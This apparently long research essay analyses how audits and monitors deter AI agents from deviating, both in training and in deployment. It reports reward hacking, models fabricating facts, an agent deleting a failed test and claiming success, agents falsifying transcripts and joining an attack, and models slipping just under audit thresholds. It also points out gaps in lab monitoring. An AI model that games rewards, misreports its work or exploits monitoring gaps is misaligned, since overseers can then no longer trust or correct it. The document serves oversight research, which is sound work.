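The last plan does at least as well as the third in both columns. Compared with the list of 40 streams, it yields 15 fewer compliant agents if the monitor is useless and 60 more if it works. If the developer wants as many agents as possible to comply on average, it should choose the last plan unless it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that agents can get past the monitor. Agents on the 25 strict streams also keep complying if the other agents all deviate and flood the auditors with flags, provided the developer gives the strict streams priority. None of these plans helps against deviations that the audit itself would miss.

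The developer can choose the strict streams by risk without letting agents steer the audits, as long as it judges risk by facts the agents can't influence. For example, it could put every stream with access to customer records on the strict list. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest weighting the floor toward factors already known to be critical for safety or often underreported.

Blind audits also help estimate how many deviations the monitor misses. Suppose that over 20 days the developer audits all 100 flagged pieces of work and finds 10 deviations, and audits 100 of the 1,900 unflagged pieces and finds one. Dividing 11 deviations by 200 audits gives a rate of 5.5%, which is far too high because flagged work is over-represented in the audits. Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by weighting each audited piece by the inverse of its chance of selection. The one unflagged deviation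 then counts as 19, and the estimated rate is 29 in 2,000, or about 1.5%. The monitor has apparently missed two thirds of the deviations. This estimate is rough, since finding one more deviation among the audited unflagged pieces would raise the rate to 2.4%.

The plan with 25 strict streams has no blind audits in the 75 lax streams, where agents that can get past the monitor would deviate. Moving one audit a day to the lax streams reduces the number of strict streams from 25 to 20. If a tenth of the unflagged work in the lax streams contained deviations, thirty of these blind audits would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If they did, the developer would have reason to trust its flags less and move more of its budget to blind audits.

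## Whether AI agents respond to the odds of an audit

An audit can change an AI agent's behavior in two ways. During training, it changes the reward for a piece of work, and the training algorithm then makes that kind of work more or less likely, even if the model doesn't know that audits exist. After deployment, the model's weights usually stay fixed, so the odds of an audit matter only if they appear in the agent's context or if training has already shaped the model's behavior around them. A model could respond strongly in one way and not at all in the other, so each needs its own evidence.

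### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

If an agent cares only about the average penalty, a 2% chance of losing 50 deters it as well as a 20% chance of losing 5. This is why Becker's argument favors rare audits with heavy fines. In October 2026, Zixiao Wang and colleagues tested the argument on a language model during training (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*).

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to answer ordinary requests. A reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is, scored every answer. It gave higher scores to confident details but couldn't check them. After training without audits, Qwen3-1.7B invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% of tests. The researchers used the average score of two larger reward models as a measure of true quality. They use "rent" to mean the amount by which the smaller reward model's score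 exceeds that average.

Let $z_g$ be an answer's true score and $\rho$ its rent, both in standard deviations. An unaudited answer earns the cheap score, $z_g+\rho$. An audited answer earns

$$R=z_g-F\max(0,\rho-\tau),$$

where $F$ is the fine per unit of rent and $\tau$ is a tolerance that 90% of the starting model's answers stay within. An audit therefore takes away the rent and also fines whatever exceeds the tolerance.

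The researchers trained three models with different random seeds at each of three audit rates, keeping the audit rate times the fine equal to 1. Two judge models from another family then compared each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's.

| Audit rate | Fine | Share of comparisons won | Share of the cheap score's gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
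| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

Across the three audit rates with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare, heavy fines worked only slightly better than no audits. Under the rule Wang and colleagues set before the experiment, this counts as evidence that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity.

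However, nearly all of the increase came between 2% and 5%. The difference between 5% and 20% was only 0.005, smaller than the variation among the seeds at 5%. Rare fines also look more effective in the last column than in the judges' scores. Auditing 2% of answers halved the share of rent, as auditing 5% did, but the judges saw almost no improvement in the answers. The researchers rely on the judges because audits put the true score into training, so it is no longer an independent measure.

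Short pilot runs tested how large the expected fine must be to deter gaming. Expected fines of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 closed 17%, 20% and 44% of the gap in rent between no audits and auditing everything. An extra unit of rent earns the agent 1 when there is no audit, so in theory the agent will gain from gaming until the expected fine is close to 1. The pilot results are consistent with a deterrence threshold near 1, but three values can't distinguish a threshold from a smooth curve.

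### Why equal expected fines can teach unequally

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in the training signal. Their algorithm generates eight answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. The lowest relative reward was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at an audit rate of 20%, and −28.7 at a rate of 2%, so a few fined answers dominated each update.

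Suppose all eight answers are equally good and exceed the tolerance by half a unit, and an audit fines one of them 25. The other seven then each score about 3.6 above average, although they contain just as much rent. These errors cancel out over many audits, but a training run may be too short for that to happen. At an audit rate of 2%, about 85% of prompts have no audited answer, and rent still earns extra reward on those prompts. At a rate of 20%, only 17% of prompts have no audited answer.

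The reward formula gives another reason, besides the researchers' point about noise. An audit removes the rent as well as imposing the fine, so equal expected fines don't mean equal expected losses. If an answer is already at the tolerance, adding a unit of rent raises the reward by 1 without an audit and lowers it by $F$ with one. At an audit rate of $p$, the average change in reward is $1-p(1+F)$.

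| Audit rate | Fine | Average change in reward | Standard deviation | Answers needed for the average to equal one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −0.02 | 7.1 | about 127,000 |
| 5% | 20 | −0.05 | 4.6 | about 8,400 |
| 20% | 5 | −0.20 | 2.4 | about 140 |

All three schemes make extra rent unprofitable, but the one with the heaviest fines does so by the smallest margin and with the most noise. The training run contained about 307,000 answers. The last column is only a rough guide, since answers differ in many ways besides rent, but it shows how a penalty that is large enough in theory can be almost undetectable to a learning algorithm.

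Wang and colleagues checked whether the extra true scores from audits could explain their result. At a 5% audit rate, audits without a fine raised the win rate by 0.014, and adding a fine of 20 raised it by another 0.029. They conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect. The check is convincing at 5% but is weaker evidence for a 20% rate, where audits replace four times as many scores with true ones.

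Some training methods could handle rare fines better than others. Developers can cap extreme rewards to keep training stable, but capping a fine of 50 at 5 would also cut the expected fine by 90%.

### Random and targeted audits in training

The same researchers also tried aiming audits at suspicious answers. They audited an answer whenever the cheap reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from another family did. They set the threshold so that 5% of the starting model's answers would be audited, and set the fine at 20.

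The targeted rule won 0.731 of the comparisons, compared with 0.709 for random audits at 5%. The difference could be due to chance, since the interval for it runs from −0.010 to 0.053. The targeted rule also audited more answers than planned, 8.2%, because the two reward models disagreed more often as the model changed. Per thousand audits, it raised the win rate by 0.0026, compared with 0.0028 for random audits, so Wang and colleagues conclude that random audits are just as efficient.

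That conclusion depends on using the 5% rate for comparison. Random audits at a 20% rate raised the win rate by only about 0.0008 per thousand and used 2.4 times as many audits as the targeted rule, which had a higher win rate. The study didn't include random audits at 8.2%, which would have been the fairest comparison. The results show that random audits have a more predictable cost, but not that suspicion is useless as a guide to what to audit.

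A targeted rule also gives the model a threshold to stay below. The researchers found 3.7% more answers just under the threshold than a smooth distribution would have, compared with 0.1% more in a run with random audits. They call this only a first sign of evasion because the interval for the difference, −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, includes zero. The share of audited answers rose during training, so the model didn't evade audits on a large scale.

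Random audits at rates well below 100% can work when a model already does the right thing some of the time. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but a faulty checker checked only the last two. The prompt contained a wrong answer that would pass the check. Before the audits, the researchers trained the model on a mixture with 30% correct answers. Correct answers then became more common and cheating rarer, whether the researchers audited 100%, 50% or 25% of the answers that passed.

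Training a model not to cheat is harder when it always cheats. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers training in which each answer's reward counts only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. If every answer in a group cheats, auditing the whole group finds every violation but lowers all the rewards equally, so the relative rewards don't change and the model learns nothing from the audits.

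### Why a team can stay silent

Teams of agents can get stuck in bad behavior even when every agent's reward fully accounts for the audits. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies teams that had learned to hide unsafe work before audits began. The paper was partly motivated by a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and some 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In the transcripts that the evaluation group METR reviewed, no agent tried to alert a human.

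In the game, a team earns a shared reward for completed tasks, including unsafe ones. Several agents witness each task, and a report from any one of them stops it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work.

Let $p$ now stand for the probability that an agent stays silent, instead of the audit rate. Let $B$ be the team's reward if every task is completed, and let $D$ be what the team expects to lose if every agent stays silent, including fines weighted by the odds of an audit. Each task has $k$ witnesses. The agents share one policy, but each makes its own random decision. A task is completed only if all $k$ witnesses stay silent, which happens with probability $p^k$. Each agent's expected fine is proportional to $p$. The team's expected reward is therefore

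$$J(p)=Bp^k-Dp.$$

The team earns zero if every agent reports and $B-D$ if every agent stays silent. When $D$ exceeds $B$, reporting is the best policy. Since $p^k$ is never larger than $p$, $J(p)$ is at most $(B-D)p$, which is negative for any $p$ above zero.

But training moves in small steps and follows the slope of the reward, which is

$$J'(p)=kBp^{k-1}-D.$$

At complete silence the slope is $kB-D$. If $D$ is less than $kB$, this is positive, so a little less silence lowers the reward and training pushes the team back. A team can therefore remain silent whenever $D$ lies between $B$ and $kB$, even though it would earn more by reporting. The slope changes sign at

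$$p_*=\left(\frac{D}{kB}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

Teams drift toward silence if they start above $p_*$ and toward reporting if they start below it. In an example from the paper, $B=1$, $D=1.5$ and $k=4$, so $p_*$ is about 0.72.

| Probability of silence | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if agents decide separately | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.81 | −0.69 | −0.37 | 0 |
| Reward if one draw decides for all | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.36 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 |

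Suppose each witness on a silent team starts to report 1% of the time. Each task has four witnesses, so the team loses almost 4% of its tasks, worth about 0.039, but saves only 1% of its fines, worth 0.015. If the witnesses always reported, the team would lose each task only once and save all the fines, so it would come out ahead. A little reporting loses more than it saves because different witnesses' reports usually stop different tasks.

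### Three ways out of the trap

The auditor could raise $D$ above $kB$ (from 1.5 to more than 4 in the example), but there are easier ways to make reporting learnable.

One is a common draw, a single random choice that decides whether all the agents report or all stay silent. A task is then completed with probability $p$ instead of $p^k$, and the expected reward is $(B-D)p$, the second row of the table. When $D$ exceeds $B$, this line slopes toward reporting at every value of $p$. It is also the concave envelope of the curve for separate decisions, because that curve is convex. The mixture helps the team learn here, whereas in the earlier sections it helped the principal get more from a limited budget.

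Another is to train a separate policy for each witness role. Suppose every task has four witnesses, each in a different role. The auditor can concentrate its audits on one role until that role's expected penalties slightly exceed $B$. Silence can't earn that role more than $B$ whatever the others do, so its policy learns to report. Because its reports stop every task, the other three roles have nothing to gain from silence, and even a small expected loss from staying silent makes them report too. Casheekar and Tangirala prove that in a symmetric family of such games, the cheapest reliable audits cost exactly $k$ times as much for one shared policy as for one policy per role.

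The more general test is whether the auditor can order the groups so that each group's expected penalties exceed the reward its silence could still bring once all the earlier groups report. This reward counts each remaining task once for every witness in the group. If such an order exists, exact training updates lead to universal reporting from any starting point where agents report at least occasionally.

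The auditor could also fine silent witnesses only when an unsafe task is completed. If the team has one task with two witnesses and silence has no other penalty, the expected reward becomes $(B-D)p^2$. Once $D$ exceeds $B$, this reward always rises as the witnesses become more likely to report, with the same total fine.

### Testing the trap in training

To test these predictions, Casheekar and Tangirala trained teams of 64 agents on 24 networks of tasks and witnesses. The agents were small neural networks with a single hidden layer, not language models. Each team faced 128 tasks with four or eight witnesses each. In half the situations the tasks were legitimate and reporting them was a mistake, so a team couldn't succeed by reporting everything. Each run started from a neural network that had learned to stay silent, with an agent reporting only about once in 80,000 decisions.

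The main comparison was between two ways of grouping the agents, with the same audits in both. One put witnesses of the same task into different networks, and the other shuffled the agents among groups of the same sizes. A run counted as a full recovery if the team completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

| Arrangement, with the same audit budget | Unsafe tasks completed | Full recoveries in 48 runs |
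|---|---|---|
| Witnesses in separate networks | 51.2% | 9 |
| Agents shuffled among the networks | 84.8% | 0 |
| Witnesses in separate networks, same audit rate for all | 99.95% | 0 |
| One network, separate decisions | 99.99% | 0 |
| One network, common draw | below 0.01% | 48 |

Separating the witnesses reduced unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 21.03 to 45.13. But full recovery was rare, and eight of the nine cases came from ring-shaped networks. The audits had also been designed for the separated groups. When the researchers redesigned them for the shuffled groups, the advantage fell to 26.03 points. Doubling both budgets as well reduced it to 4.78 points, with an interval that includes zero. A developer that can run more audits may therefore not need to separate its agents.

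Equal audit rates also failed in the hundred streams, where an even rate below the threshold deterred no agents. In both cases, the successful audits concentrated on a minority of agents, here leaving 40 to 51 of the 64 unaudited. The unaudited agents in the hundred streams kept deviating, but here they can learn to report because the audited agents remove the reward for silence.

Part of the difficulty was that reports were rare during training. In the median case, about 82% of training batches contained no report of an unsafe task, so those batches gave the algorithm no example of what reporting earns. Training four times as long on a subset of the networks reduced unsafe completions from 42% to 27% for teams with separated witnesses.

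The trap also exists when reports are common. The researchers reset some networks so that every agent reported 5% of the time. This was still above the turning point, which was at most 0.85 in every case, so in theory the agents should fall silent again. The team with one shared network did so in all 72 runs.

A later experiment on 24 new networks gives the clearest evidence that audits should be designed for learning as well as for incentives. It compared audit plans with the same budget and the same total expected penalty. One plan was based on the condition for learning. Another maximized the smallest ratio of penalties to gains from silence across all groups of agents that might stay silent, which would be a sensible goal if agents simply compared complete policies and chose the best. Teams completed 57.4% of unsafe tasks under the learning plan and 99.6% under the other. Even under the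 learning plan, only 22 of 192 runs recovered fully.

The common draw worked in every run, but it makes the whole team report or stay silent together, so it would fail if unsafe and legitimate tasks arrived at the same time. It also changed how the algorithm explored, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the changed reward curve. The auditor in these games knew which situations were unsafe, which a real auditor often has to find out.

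### Agents that read about audits

A deployed agent isn't fined thousands of times, so it has to act on what it reads. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. Ten were open models that a company could run itself, and the other two were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model had to recommend one of five printer toner suppliers. A state regulation covered purchases over \$1,000 from suppliers without an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged \$5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one \$2,800, so breaking the rule saved \$2,400.

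The experiment compares three theories of why people obey rules. In deterrence theory, compliance depends on the expected penalty. In legitimacy theory, people obey rules because they accept the authority behind them, so a clear command should matter even without a penalty. In theories of social norms, compliance depends mainly on what others do and approve of.

The researchers therefore varied both the wording and the enforcement. In the prompt, they presented the rule as a command, a neutral notice, or a notice with an added statement that compliance wasn't mandatory. They either left out enforcement or described a random audit as "unlikely but possible", "possible" or "likely", with fines of \$2,400, \$4,800 and \$7,200 respectively. They tested each model 25 times on each combination. The table shows the simple average of the twelve compliance rates.

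| Wording of the rule | No enforcement mentioned | Unlikely audit, \$2,400 | Possible audit, \$4,800 | Likely audit, \$7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral notice | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Not mandatory | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

When the prompt mentioned enforcement, compliance under every wording rose as enforcement got stronger, as deterrence theory predicts. But wording mattered just as much. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely, from 43.5% compliance over the whole table for the least compliant model to 89.5% for the most. GPT-OSS-120B obeyed the command every time, whatever the penalty. Gemini 3 Flash also obeyed it every time when the prompt didn't mention enforcement, but only 34% of the time when an unlikely audit carried a small fine.

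Okamoto and colleagues compare this drop to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centers, in which parents came late more often after the centers introduced a fine. Parents seemed to treat the fine as a price for being late and to feel less obliged to come on time. Okamoto and colleagues argue that deterrence theory can't explain why adding a penalty reduces compliance.

Expected costs could explain some of this. A model that reads only that a rule exists may assume a serious penalty, and learning that audits are unlikely and fines are small would then lower the penalty it expects. The last row of the table fits this account. When the prompt said that the rule was optional, a model had little reason to assume any penalty, and adding the small fine raised compliance from 15% to 34%. The effect of wording is harder to explain this way. Gemini's compliance under the neutral notice fell from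 64% to 28% when the researchers called the same \$4,800 payment a "charge" instead of a "fine".

Social information also had large effects. With a small fine and a neutral notice, news that another office had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. This message also strengthened deterrence, because the \$4,800 fine it reported was twice the amount in the rule. A message about pressure from local community groups, which carried no penalty, raised average compliance to 94%, from 69% when no enforcement was mentioned.

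### How well the models calculated

If the company keeps the savings after paying a fine, breaking the rule is cheaper unless the expected fine exceeds \$2,400. With the largest fine, the expected fine reaches that amount at an audit probability of only one third, and an audit was "likely" according to the prompt.

One version of the prompt almost told the models to make this calculation. It included a board policy that put cost first, counted fines as a cost, and ruled out compliance when the expected fine was below the extra price of a certified supplier. When an audit was likely and the fine was \$7,200, complying minimized expected costs, but the models complied only 29% of the time on average, compared with 92% without the policy. Many of them seem to have followed the general message to save money without doing the arithmetic.

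Time pressure had an even stronger effect. When an employee said that delivery in a week was too slow and the fine was small, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the neutral notice. Certified suppliers took at least seven days to deliver and the others took at most three, so urgency raised the gain from breaking the rule. A deterrence threshold estimated without time pressure could therefore be much too low when a purchase is urgent.

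These results can't show whether the certainty or the severity of a penalty matters more to a deployed agent, because the fine and the likelihood of an audit always rose together and the models saw the likelihood only in words. Also, the company would pay the fine, not the agent, so the experiment tests how a model weighs risks on behalf of the company that uses it. But a developer that audits its own agents wants to know whether a model changes its behavior to avoid penalties on itself, such as retraining or a loss of permissions.

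In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models simulated people deciding whether to commit crimes. Simulated crime fell as the prompt described harsher punishment, and it disappeared when the prompt said that serious consequences were likely. These results call for caution because a model in that role may be reproducing what it has learned about human offenders.

Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and found that 96% came with an explanation that mentioned the rule, its enforcement or the fine. This is encouraging for auditors, since most of these agents weren't hiding what they did. The share of violations without such an explanation was highest for two of the more compliant models, so a model that rarely breaks rules isn't necessarily easier to audit.

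### Penalties on the agent itself

*Incentive-Responsive Agents*, which Jipu Su published in November 2026, comes closer to the developer's problem. It describes a system that sets an agent's computing budget, permissions and bonuses according to its verified results. The audit scheduler can use several kinds of check, such as an executable test or a review of tool logs. It looks for the set of checks that is most likely to expose a false claim without exceeding the audit budget, assuming that the checks are independent. It then assigns audits at random.

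Su tested the whole system in a simulation of 3,000 tasks, repeated with 20 random seeds. The share of claimed successes that were false fell from 33.3% with a fixed prompt to 11.5% with the full system. Removing verification raised that share only to 13.7%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system. The simulation can't show that language models respond to audits, because Su programmed the simulated agent to make fewer false claims when verification was stronger. Su also didn't test the system with predictable audits, so the simulation doesn't measure what randomizing them adds.

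A separate experiment used two real language models and 60 tasks whose answers a program could check. It varied the wording of the prompt and the computing resources, but not the odds of an audit. Half the prompts said the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. With the ordinary budget, the models succeeded 86.7% of the time with this message and 90.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. False claims made up at most 1.7% of the results.

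The toner experiment suggests that a few words about fines can greatly change a model's choice, while Su's suggests that words about the agent's own job may change nothing. The two results may be compatible, since a fine on the company is a fact about the task, unlike a threat to the agent. But Su's models already solved three of the four task types every time, which left little room for improvement and little misbehavior to deter. How plainly the prompt states the incentive also matters. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, commercial models followed audit incentives much less reliably when the prompt didn't show the payoffs.

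### Audit rules that training can reach

An audit rule can satisfy every incentive constraint and still never lead a model in training to comply, as the silent teams show. Contract theory usually assumes that an agent knows all its options and picks the best, so a rule that satisfies the incentive constraint gets the desired behavior by definition. A model in training instead changes its behavior gradually, based on the rewards for what it happened to try.

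The deterrence threshold is still useful as a minimum. If the audit rate is below it, deviations earn more reward on average than compliance, and training will tend to reinforce them. Exactly at the threshold, the usual convention is that an indifferent agent does what the principal wants, but training has no equivalent rule. In the running case, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of 3, auditing 25% of actions gives compliance and deviation the same average reward, so training favors neither. At 26%, the average reward for deviating is only 0.04 lower than for complying. At 30%, it is 0.20 lower, which gives the model a much clearer signal to learn from.

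A developer that wants audits to shape a model in training should therefore audit at a rate well above the threshold, rather than audit rarely and rely on enormous penalties. It should also start auditing while the model still complies some of the time. If the model has stopped complying, audits have no good behavior to reinforce, so the developer may first have to train it on examples of good behavior.

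For agents already in use, the plan with 40 strict streams works only if an agent complies when it reads that its stream has a 25% audit rate, while an identical agent deviates when it reads that its stream won't be audited. None of these experiments tested that assumption. A test would have to state the audit rate as a number, vary it while keeping the penalty fixed, and make the agent bear the penalty.

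## Where the contract model does and does not describe AI developers

The largest AI companies no longer work like the developer with a hundred streams, who audits ten pieces of work a day and never looks at most of the rest. In March 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor read everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, and the company sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. By October the system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders.

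Anthropic's coverage was less complete. In August it acknowledged that its monitoring still missed some employees and some use of sensitive computing clusters. At the end of that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the monitoring now covered most of the remaining internal use of Anthropic's frontier agents. GovAI, an AI governance research center, wrote in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that these two companies were the only ones that it knew of that had published anything about such monitoring, so there is no comparable figure for Google DeepMind. Google, like Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, did give METR non-public information about its monitoring for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

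High coverage can still leave an agent unwatched. OpenAI's monitor missed only 0.1% of coding transcripts, but these came mainly from unusual or local setups, where an agent's chance of review was zero. If the gaps had been random, no agent could have counted on being skipped. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the monitoring wasn't running. Anthropic likewise monitored its coding agents but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward, and its July incidents happened in evaluations. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported further gaps in OpenAI's system as of July in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

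### What is still scarce

When a monitoring model reads nearly everything, the audit rate for automated review is close to one, so the developer has nothing to randomize at that level. Deterrence then depends on the share of deviations the monitor catches. In the running case, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, a monitor that reads every action has to catch at least a quarter of deviations to deter them.

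Human attention is scarce at every company that has described its practice. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's study of its own staff. By August, the agents that employees started and steered worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week.

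People who have to check everything also check badly. In March 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its users by default before it ran a command, and they approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic has since made automated checks the default. With that change it reported a trial with 1,053 paid testers, in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%, according to Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026). In the running case, human review this weak would deter agents only if it covered every command and the loss rose from 3 to about 6.4. The automated check would deter them even if it covered only 28% of commands. However, a user clicking through prompts isn't an auditor, so these figures are weak evidence about an expert who spends an hour on one piece of work. If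 anything, they are a reason to prefer a few long checks to many short ones.

Layers of review save human time, but each layer misses some real deviations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them and severe overstatement of success in another 2% or so. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Suppose 2% of work contains a deviation, and a monitor flags 60% of deviations and 5% of honest work, as in the earlier example. A second, more expensive model then reviews the flags and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

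| Out of 10,000 pieces of work | Real deviations | Honest work | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 120 | 490 | 20% |
| Passed on to people | 108 | about 25 | 81% |

The second model cuts the human workload from 610 cases to about 133 and lowers the detection rate from 60% to 54%. If people then wrongly dismiss a third of the real cases they see, detection falls to 36%. The detection rate after human review is the $d$ in the formula for the deterrence threshold, and outsiders can't calculate it for Anthropic or OpenAI. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harm a misaligned agent might do, but not how many of these attacks get past the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, which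 is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives and left the environments in use.

Strong monitors are scarce too. The best reviewer is usually one of the most expensive models to run, and when the agent is the company's newest model, there may be no stronger model to watch it. A developer that can run an investigative agent on only some transcripts faces the budget problem of the hundred streams, with computing time in place of auditors' hours. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it tests its monitoring. If it draws some of that traffic at random, these audits provide a minimum level of blind checks.

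The third scarce resource is time. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes another 180 actions in the half hour before a person looks at the case. A penalty can discourage those actions in advance but can't undo them.

### An agent without a wage

The coin toss between two contracts raised the principal's profit by a quarter, but little of that gain carries over to an AI agent. The principal gained because it could give the agent the same average utility for less money. This required an agent that was paid, disliked uneven pay and could refuse the offer. A developer doesn't pay its coding agent, and the agent has no other job to go to, so the Lagrange multiplier on the participation constraint is zero. Without that constraint, the principal in the example would ask for effort, pay 1 for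 success and nothing for failure, and earn 0.80. Mixing in a second contract would not increase its profit.

The scheme in which a coin toss decides which of two tasks counts may not work on AI models, because it requires an agent that dislikes risk, and a developer can't assume that a model does. Training can produce a similar effect to risk aversion, since an algorithm that caps extreme rewards gives a very large fine the same effect as a moderate one. But this weakens rare fines, and the developer still saves nothing by making rewards less variable.

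The argument for dividing an audit budget unevenly still applies to AI developers. It requires that the number of audits is limited and that auditing below some threshold deters nobody, and neither condition depends on the agent's pay or attitude to risk. The multiplier in that problem is the value of one more audit, which matters to a developer as much as to a police force.

Having no wage to pay also gives the developer a tool that an employer would find expensive. Suppose that during training, an agent whose honest work is audited receives a bonus $b$. Deviating stops paying when

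$$p\,b\;\ge\;(1-p)\,g-pL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\;\ge\;\frac{g}{g+L+b}.$$

With a bonus of 3, the threshold audit rate falls from 25% to about 14%, so ten audits a day cover 70 streams instead of 40. Unlike a contractor's bonus, which is money, a training reward is a number the developer chooses. Such rewards are limited by how well the model learns from them. In the experiments on audits during training, a small model learned less well from rare, large signals than from frequent, moderate ones.

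### Penalties that teach evasion

Contract theory treats the chance of detection as a property of the audit. In training, it can also depend on what the developer does with the result. If the developer lowers the reward whenever a monitor flags an answer, training favors both honest answers and answers that fool the monitor. Suppose this reduces the detection rate from 80% to 20%. In the running case, an audit rate of 31% was enough to deter the agent before the drop, but no audit rate is enough after it.

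Anthropic saw something like this in February, while training its model Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environments. An employer can't return a worker to an earlier state, so a developer that notices the problem in time has an advantage over the principal in the theory.

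Developers sometimes avoid penalizing what they detect, because penalties can teach a model to evade detection. Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment, and modified the version used during training so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. It also tries not to train on models' written reasoning because it is concerned that this teaches them to hide their thinking, although it did so by accident in some runs. These practices depart from the contract model, in which an audit is useful only if it has consequences. A developer may get more from a monitor that never affects rewards and so stays accurate. The developer could use one monitor to set rewards and keep another out of training to measure what the first one misses.

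### Losing access

After deployment the usual penalty is a restriction, such as the loss of permissions. *Blackwell Boundaries* describes this as repeated monitoring, with a review after every block of $n$ tasks and a restriction if at least one of the $n$ signals is bad. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent gives to the next period relative to the current one. For one type of deviation, each signal is bad with probability 2/5, and the rule deters a one-time gain $g$ if

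$$g\;\le\;\delta^n\left[1-\left(\tfrac35\right)^n\right]L.$$

Longer blocks make a bad signal more likely but delay the penalty. With $\delta=0.9$ and a loss of 3, three tasks per review is best.

| Tasks per review | Largest gain deterred, by the formula | Deviating agents restricted | Honest agents restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.71 | 78% | 88% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

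The last column shows that the rule doesn't work. In the paper's own numbers, honest work produces the bad signal half the time, more often than this deviation does. The formula leaves honest agents out, so it counts a restriction as a reason to comply when complying makes a restriction more likely. Treating the other signal as bad only moves the problem, because a second type of deviation produces that one less often than honest work. (The paper's text does name the other signal, but its formulas fit the one used here.)

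Under a better rule, the developer checks for unusual patterns in both directions. Suppose it collects a hundred signals and restricts the agent if at most 45 or at least 61 are of the first kind. It then restricts about 20% of honest agents, 87% of agents that deviate in the first way and over 99% of those that deviate in the second. If the agent gives the next period a weight of 0.999, a loss of 3 deters a gain of about 1.8. If the weight is 0.9, a penalty a hundred periods away deters almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that one deviation affects all hundred signals, as a back door in a shared code library might. An agent that had to deviate a hundred times to affect them all would also gain a hundred times.

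Deterrence requires an agent that cares about later access. A model that pursues only the current task has a $\delta$ close to zero, so the threat of losing access next week doesn't affect it. Restrictions are still useful because an agent without permissions can't do further harm. But the best way to divide the audits changes when the aim is to remove agents rather than deter them. If all hundred agents deviate regardless of the odds of an audit, ten thorough audits a day catch ten of them whichever agents the developer audits, so the list of 40 strict streams loses its advantage.

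### Audits that miss the action

An audit may not show what the agent did, even when an expert reads the whole transcript. Henry reports that after the Hugging Face breach, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

A more accurate monitor isn't always more useful. *Blackwell Boundaries* compares two monitors, each with two possible signals, for an agent that is equally likely to be honest, to deviate in one way, or to deviate in another. Leaving an honest agent alone is worth 2, restricting an agent that deviates in either way is worth 1, and mistakes are worth 0.

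| Chance of the first signal | Honest | First deviation | Second deviation | Value of the best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper monitor | 50% | 20% | 80% | 0.667 |
| Blunter monitor | 50% | 40% | 73% | 0.711 |

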